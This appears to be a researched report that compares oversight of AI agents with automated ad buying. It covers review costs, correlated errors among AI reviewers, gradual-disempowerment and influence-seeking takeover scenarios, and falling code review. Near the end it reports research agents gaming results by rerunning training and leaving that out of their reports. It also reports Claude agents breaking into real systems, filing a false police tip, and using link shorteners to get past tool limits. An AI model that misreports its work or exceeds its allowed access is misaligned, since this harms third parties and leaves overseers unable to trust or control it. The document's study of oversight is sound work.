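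Responsibility for an agent may be split between the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent and the firm that uses it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for agents, discusses linking agents to "A-corps", companies with human owners and their own assets. Code that a firm writes for its own use is the simplest case, because the team that accepts a change often has to repair it too. Purchasing could become the most like advertising. A supplier that earns a percentage of what its agent spends has the same conflict of interest as a demand-side platform.

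Competition affects all four kinds of work, but most directly customer service, where firms can easily compare the cost of each conversation. It doesn't necessarily rule out checking the agents' work. If a person handles a complaint for $5 and an agent does it for 50 cents, a firm that adds a $1.50 check still spends $3 less per complaint than rivals who use people, though $1.50 more than rivals who use unchecked agents.

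Of the four kinds of work, research summaries are most like ad impressions, followed by routine customer service. Large purchases and code with good tests are least like ad impressions.

### Ten thousand actions a month

Suppose a firm's customer service agent takes 10,000 actions a month. Two percent are faulty and cost the firm $15 each. A reviewer catches 80% of the faults, and each check costs $1.50. By the review rule used for ads, a check saves

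0.02 × $15 × 0.8 = $0.24

on average, or about a sixth of its cost. The firm does better to check nothing and lose $3,000 a month, which it may never see.

An ad can waste no more than its price, leaving aside any scandal over where it appears. An agent's mistake can cost far more than the task was worth. Suppose each action also has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss, perhaps by sending customers' records to the wrong company. If the reviewer catches 80% of these errors too, they add

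0.00001 × $1,000,000 × 0.8 = $8

to the value of each check. Checking every action is now worth more than five times what it costs. Yet the firm has a 74% chance of seeing no such error in 30,000 actions, or three months of work.

A manager who dropped the reviewers for those three months would therefore probably report a success. The firm would save $45,000 on checks and lose only $7,200 more to small faults. Its accounts wouldn't show the $240,000 of large losses that the reviewers would, on average, have prevented.

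Waiting longer doesn't help much. Checking everything pays for itself if the chance of the million-dollar error is above roughly 1 in 635,000 per action. To be 95% confident that the risk was lower than that, the firm would need about 1.9 million actions without such an error, which would take nearly 16 years. The possibility of a large loss makes checking agents more valuable than checking ads, but it doesn't make it easier for the firm to see that it needs to check.

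The firm may not have to check every action. Suppose only one action in a hundred, such as exporting data, can cause the large loss, and the firm knows which actions those are. The table shows the firm's average monthly costs.

| What the firm checks | Cost of checks | Small faults | Large errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $3,000 | $100,000 | $103,000 |
| Everything | $15,000 | $600 | $20,000 | $35,600 |
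| Only the risky 1% | $150 | $2,976 | $20,000 | $23,126 |

Checking an AI agent's risky actions, like checking websites instead of individual ad impressions, uses a little human attention where it prevents the most loss. This works only if someone can predict which actions are dangerous.

### Mistakes that repeat

People who commit ad fraud study the filters and change their methods to get past them. An AI agent that misreads a refund policy usually isn't trying to evade review, and it may well repeat the mistake. If one misread clause causes all 200 of the month's faults, a reviewer who notices it once can correct the agent's instructions. Catching the error could be worth $3,000 a month, although under the review rule it counts as $15.

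A firm should therefore check a sample even when checking every action would lose money. Reviewing 500 random actions costs $750 and would find about eight faults, enough to show that something is wrong. But the sample has only a 0.5% chance of including a million-dollar error.

Repetition can also make a bad month much worse. If an update makes the agent get every action wrong, the firm loses $150,000 that month instead of $3,000. Other firms that use the same model may have the same problem at the same time.

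Some of an agent's work is easy to test. Software can run a program the agent wrote and check its output, or compare a refund with the original receipt. Advertisers had no equally easy way to find out whether a visitor was human. But tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for, and few tests exist for detecting what a research summary left out.

A second AI model could also do some of the reviewing. Assuming each check costs 2 cents, a reviewer that caught only 30% of the faults would save 9 cents per action, well above its cost. It would miss the faults it couldn't recognise, as advertisers' filters did with the bots that got past them.

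AI reviewers may be especially poor at spotting other AI models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model judged the others, it marked wrong answers as correct if they matched its own, and so overrated models weaker than itself.

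Adding more AI reviewers helps little if they all make the same mistakes. If *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of *N* reviewers, together they are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between forecasters running the same model, which makes ten of them worth only about 1.4. A market of ten such forecasters was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one working alone (70.2%).

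Different models can fail together too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Those correlations are partly a result of how forecasting works, since two people who independently give an event a 50% chance will make the same error whatever happens. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, and that the questions many models get wrong may simply be difficult. But the cause hardly matters to a firm choosing a reviewer, because errors get through if the agent and the reviewer both fail on difficult cases.

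### From hidden losses to lost control

Some researchers expect delegation to AI to have much worse consequences than wasted money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system tries to take over.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote and shop, but they also have influence because they are needed. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse an order. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. AI systems may also pursue whatever is already profitable, including things that harm people, more effectively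 than people did.

Problems in one system can then spread to others, as when companies use their profits to influence regulation. In the extreme case, people would no longer control enough resources to survive.

Competition between firms is the part of this argument closest to advertising. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, so companies that insist on strict oversight would lose business to those that don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests this could begin before agents work alone, if teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working without AI while producing work that fits human values less well.

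Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at achieving goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crime, but much worse at achieving ones that aren't, such as preventing crime. As AI improves, this gap grows. People can correct the measures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complicated for that. Society could keep looking prosperous, and people might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

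Click rates in advertising are a small example of this, though it took fraudsters to exploit them. Christiano's scenario doesn't require fraudsters, because a system that tries enough strategies will find unwanted ways to raise the number.

The second half of the post deals with AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well as long as that helped them gain influence, and would learn to pass whatever tests people set. This would remove the main advantage of checking agents rather than ads, because a reviewer would again face an adversary. Christiano also worries that if people fix every small failure quickly, they may see no medium-sized ones before a large failure they can't recover from. The firm in the example above has a similar problem, because it can't learn about the million-dollar error from its small faults. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he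 added that once people have delegated work to billions of AI systems, they may have no alternative and no power to reverse the decision.

### Reasons to expect a correction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept part of the argument about competition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that if a person must approve every action, the person usually ends up approving without checking, or the system loses out to a less safe product. But they point out that this is an extreme form of oversight. Firms can also audit systems, monitor them for unusual behaviour, make their actions reversible and limit their access. In the worked example, the firm could stop the agent from exporting data.

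Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to do such things mostly out of self-interest, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Advertising is a difficult case for that claim, because poorly controlled ad buying made enough business sense for most advertisers to continue with it for more than a decade.

Their account of safety races fits advertising better. They argue that companies cut corners when others suffer the consequences, and stop when regulation makes the companies bear those consequences themselves. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Car crashes are hard to hide, though, and regulators knew which company to punish. Agents whose mistakes are as visible as crashes will probably follow the same course, but a misleading research summary, like a wasted ad, is harder to notice.

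*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether everyone would lose power in the scenario the paper describes. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and collect the profits. Leaders of governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to protect themselves, and their AI advisers could warn them if those advisers were truthful. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the scenario either need AI that doesn't do what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. Their rough guess is that a version in which everyone loses power even though AI behaves well is about a tenth as likely as either.

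Another argument in the notes is that a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond. The advertising case only partly supports this. Buyers had years of warnings about waste, but spending on made-for-advertising sites fell sharply only after the ANA measured how much those sites were receiving. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measurements, including one of how much money AI systems spend unsupervised.

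Christiano wrote in the comments on his post that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that he doubted a half-controlled world would last, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo problems such as manipulation by systems that maximise clicks. Advertisers did use software against the problems that software had made worse, with mixed results, but their filters were much cruder than the AI Shulman had in mind.

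In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues leave out opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, although new technologies have often provoked resistance and conflict. The YouTube boycott of 2017 supports his objection, because it brought back human reviewers. But fake traffic is harder to see than an extremist video and never provoked a comparable boycott, so the objection is weakest for hidden losses, the kind that matter here.

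### Has anyone argued from ad buying?

Kulveit and colleagues mention product recommendation, trading and logistics as decisions that people already leave to algorithms, but not ad buying. Christiano doesn't discuss it either. Writers in the trade press do compare AI with automated ad buying, but they apply the comparison to marketing. Jarboe's *AI Isn't Delivering Marketing Efficiency, It's Repeating Programmatic's Broken Promise* (2026) and MediaPost's *After 10 Years Trying To Fix Programmatic, AI Could Waste It All* (2026) both make it in their headlines. MediaPost's *Programmatic Is NOT Agentic* (2026) asks whether platforms that take more than 70% of an advertiser's money could be good agents for that advertiser, though ANA's latest figure for platform fees is 27%.

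The extension to customer service, code, purchasing and research is therefore this report's own untested inference from the history of one industry. It supports only one step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, that competing firms will delegate more than they can check. Waste in advertising is not evidence that people will lose control of culture or the state.

Agents have begun to buy ads themselves. *Faster Buying Won't Fix Programmatic Waste* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a four-week audio campaign, costing just under $10,000, that the agency Butler/Till ran through agents with iHeartMedia. Its CPM was 42% below the advertiser's benchmark for buying directly. A low CPM can be misleading, as it was for the supplier whose impressions were mostly fake. But the agents also placed 48% of the podcast ads in premium mid-episode slots, compared with 33% in the conventional plan, so at least some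 of the improvement was in quality.

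## How firms check AI agents' work so far

Marketers were handing decisions to AI before agents began buying whole campaigns. In a 2025 survey of 1,970 marketers by DoubleVerify, which checks ads and sells automated buying tools, 42% used AI or automated bidding tools from outside their buying platform and another 49% planned to, PPC Land reported. In DoubleVerify's next survey, of 2,020 marketers, only 50% used such tools, so most of the planned adoption had not yet happened. Marketers also still spent about ten hours a week adjusting campaigns by hand, just 14 minutes less than before.

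People kept working on campaigns while automation spread, but their work consisted of things like changing bids, moving budgets and setting how visible an ad has to be. Somebody doing this is changing the software's instructions, and could spend all ten hours on it without opening any of the websites where the ads run. Their continued work is therefore not clear evidence against the prediction from advertising.

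The tools may still save labour, even though hours fell only slightly. If the extra 8% of marketers account for the whole 14-minute fall, each of them saves nearly three hours a week. A difference that small could also come from chance variation in who answered.

DoubleVerify estimates that these hours cost more than $17,000 a year per employee at North American agencies, or about $32 an hour. The company has an interest in making them look wasteful, because its chief executive presents its own AI as a way to get the time back. A full estimate would subtract the losses avoided through any mistakes people catch in those hours. The survey doesn't show whether advertisers will leave agents unchecked.

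### Three times as much code

The evidence from software is much better, because software companies keep a record of who reviewed what. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads and approves before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by then AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

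The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them.

| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

These are shares of a total that grew to about 310 changes for every 100 before. The number on which a person commented therefore rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

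There was too much code for the available reviewers, but they don't seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than their colleagues' code. He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. The AI-written changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a decision.

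The company dealt with the queue by sending less work through it. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that a person had commented on took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times fell only because more changes bypassed this kind of review, some through automatic approval.

This is the clearest support so far for the prediction from advertising. A firm under pressure to produce more let human review decline. Its chosen measure of success didn't show the decline, because an accepted change counted the same whether people had reviewed it closely or nobody had read it.

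Nobody could afford to check a half-cent ad impression, but that explanation doesn't fit these code changes, which were much more expensive. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on one AI coding tool, or about $19 per change. That would buy about a quarter of an hour of a reviewer's time at an assumed $75 an hour. The company could probably have paid for more review, but it didn't have enough people who knew the code, and its target gave it little reason to slow down for them.

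### Would anyone notice the faults?

Lighter review does harm only if it lets faults through, and there were no obvious signs that it did. The share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) fell slightly. Developers opened bug fixes more often in the week or two after an AI-written change, but they also opened new features more often, by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general.

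He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It is also evidence against the prediction. Perhaps the old reviews caught little, or the AI reviewers caught the same things. Either way, the company lost little by dropping the old reviews, and its decision was sensible.

But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it. Roughly,

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × chance that someone notices a fault and undoes it

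Suppose 4% of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the team notices and undoes half of the faulty ones. It makes 20 reverts, a rate of 2%, and 20 faults stay in the program. Now AI doubles the output to 2,000 changes, of which 6% are faulty. With less time to look, the team notices only a third. It makes 40 reverts, which is still 2%, but 80 faults remain. The revert rate hasn't moved, and there are four times as many hidden faults. (These numbers are invented. Reported fraud rates have the same problem.)

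Reverts are a good way to detect faults that take a payment page down within the hour, but they reveal very little about a security hole that nobody finds for two years. He and colleagues had no records of outages or reported defects, and AI-written code became dominant only in the last months of their data, so slow faults had little time to surface.

Programmers also often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. At the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that a developer produced 1.8 times as many changes overall but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. That could mean that AI was clearing a backlog of old bugs, or that developers were fixing new ones it had introduced. The data can't separate the two. (AI tools also write tidier titles than people do, which makes their fixes easier to count.)

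So the steady revert rate is good evidence against quick, visible damage, but it provides almost no evidence about the unnoticed losses that the prediction from advertising concerns.

### Approving without comment

People at this company approved half of the changes without comment, about the same share as before AI. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, so an approval without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer didn't look. But the typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many changes this way as before, while still commenting on about three a month. Each of those approvals probably got less attention.

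The company is also only one case, and it is unusual in having generous budgets for AI tools and a public target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a milder result in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate for changes with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower.

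That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators", who seem to be the heaviest users of coding agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so their work often went unreviewed even before the drop. They may also have read their agents' code themselves, which wouldn't count as a review by someone else.

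The pattern fits the prediction fairly well, because review dropped most where one person was producing the most. But most contributors kept reviewing each other's work much as before, which limits how far the prediction applies.

AI reviewers haven't clearly relieved the pressure on developers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes tired developers and code reviews that are shallow or don't happen. In its survey, developers who used AI review reported no less trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, though they found that it helped with quality and speed. But the teams with the worst backlogs may have been the first to try it.

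At least one software company, StrongDM, gives its agents the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Online reactions were mixed, and some developers insisted that a person should always make the final decision to accept a change. StrongDM chose to drop human review, whereas in the company that He and colleagues studied, it shrank as a side effect of a target for something else. He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and choose in advance which changes don't need human review.

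### Research that only an expert would reject

Of the kinds of work agents do, research seemed the most like an ad impression. Code at least has to run, but a research report can be wrong from start to finish and still read well. Two studies from 2026 show how hard research is to check.

In Owen and Bye (2026), *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way of training AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training.

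The models' own reports were rosier. Both models had repeatedly done nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Even if a method is useless and its scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out.

Both reports also overstated how new the methods were. GPT-6 Astra, a later model, already had information about the human method and used it as the basis for its own without saying so. Little of this was strictly false, so a reader with only the report would have struggled to find the problem, and Epoch's researchers ended up checking every result.

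They had two advantages that an ordinary client wouldn't. One was the human paper, which showed what a real improvement looked like. The other was the record of the models' work, in which Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Such records can show what an agent was trying to do, which an impression log never does, so a firm that keeps and reads them has a better chance of catching a misleading report than an advertiser had of catching a bot. But reading them takes up time that the report is supposed to save the client.

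In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 to spend on the model. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's answers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference. One answer scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

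The agents competently reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result, all without human help on the engineering. This work could easily have impressed a manager, but the reasoning was flawed. One agent tested a few possible signals that a model had been given unfamiliar data. When they didn't work, it concluded that the model's inner workings contained no useful signal, which the expert who graded it called "a huge leap".

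Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt by the agents to misrepresent results. If anything, the agents were too ready to abandon their more exciting claims. The poor quality was also partly visible in the reviews that the agents got from other AI systems. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised some of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to one outside AI tool that had reviewed the early drafts more favorably.

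A firm that read those AI reviews would have had fair warning, which counts against the idea that only an expert can spot bad research. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The experiment therefore can't show whether the AI reviewer would recognise a good paper.

The experts were expensive, too. Grading each paper in depth took days of a specialist's time, which is why the study covered only two. At an assumed $100 an hour, two eight-hour days cost $1,600. Each agent had used less than half of its $3,000 budget for the model, so checking the work could cost more than the model did. (The computing time for the experiments was extra.)

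These studies support one part of the prediction, that losses from delegated research can be real and hard to see. They can't show whether firms will tolerate such losses, because both teams were looking for them.

Epoch has also tested models on the kinds of work its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. The best two models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). More firms could do this before handing work over, but testing AI is Epoch's business, so its example is weak evidence of what an ordinary company will do.

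### When the mistakes became public

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched for its agents' mistakes and published what it found. The search began with security tests in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real computer systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had set the tests up wrongly.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and reported three such incidents in July. An AI agent did the searching and missed a set of tests that also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic came across those tests in August while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

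The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude read those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. At one minute per record, a person would have needed about 74 years of full-time work to read the 9.2 million, so it's hard to see how else Anthropic could have checked them. But a Claude model was checking other Claude models, which may share its blind spots. The fourth incident came to light partly because an outsider was going to see the records, much as advertisers learned about made-for-advertising sites once their trade association measured them.

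Smaller mistakes also took a long time to surface. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic informed the police on October 7, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable. The tip had been marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but that also made a complaint from the police unlikely.

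Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. Besides submitting a sensitive form, Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

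*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless cut off live web access in all its internal evaluations. The direct losses alone would hardly have justified this, but the possibility of something worse would, and so would the embarrassment of explaining a false murder tip to the police. As with the YouTube boycott, a visible mistake brought a much stronger response than the direct losses would suggest, which supports the prediction.

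Anthropic's search is also counter-evidence, because the company looked for hidden mistakes on a very large scale and reported them itself. But few firms have such strong reasons to do so. Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, and by October it had already disclosed the more serious break-ins. It could also switch off the web fairly easily, because doing so affected only its own tests. A company whose agents need the web to serve paying customers would find that much harder.
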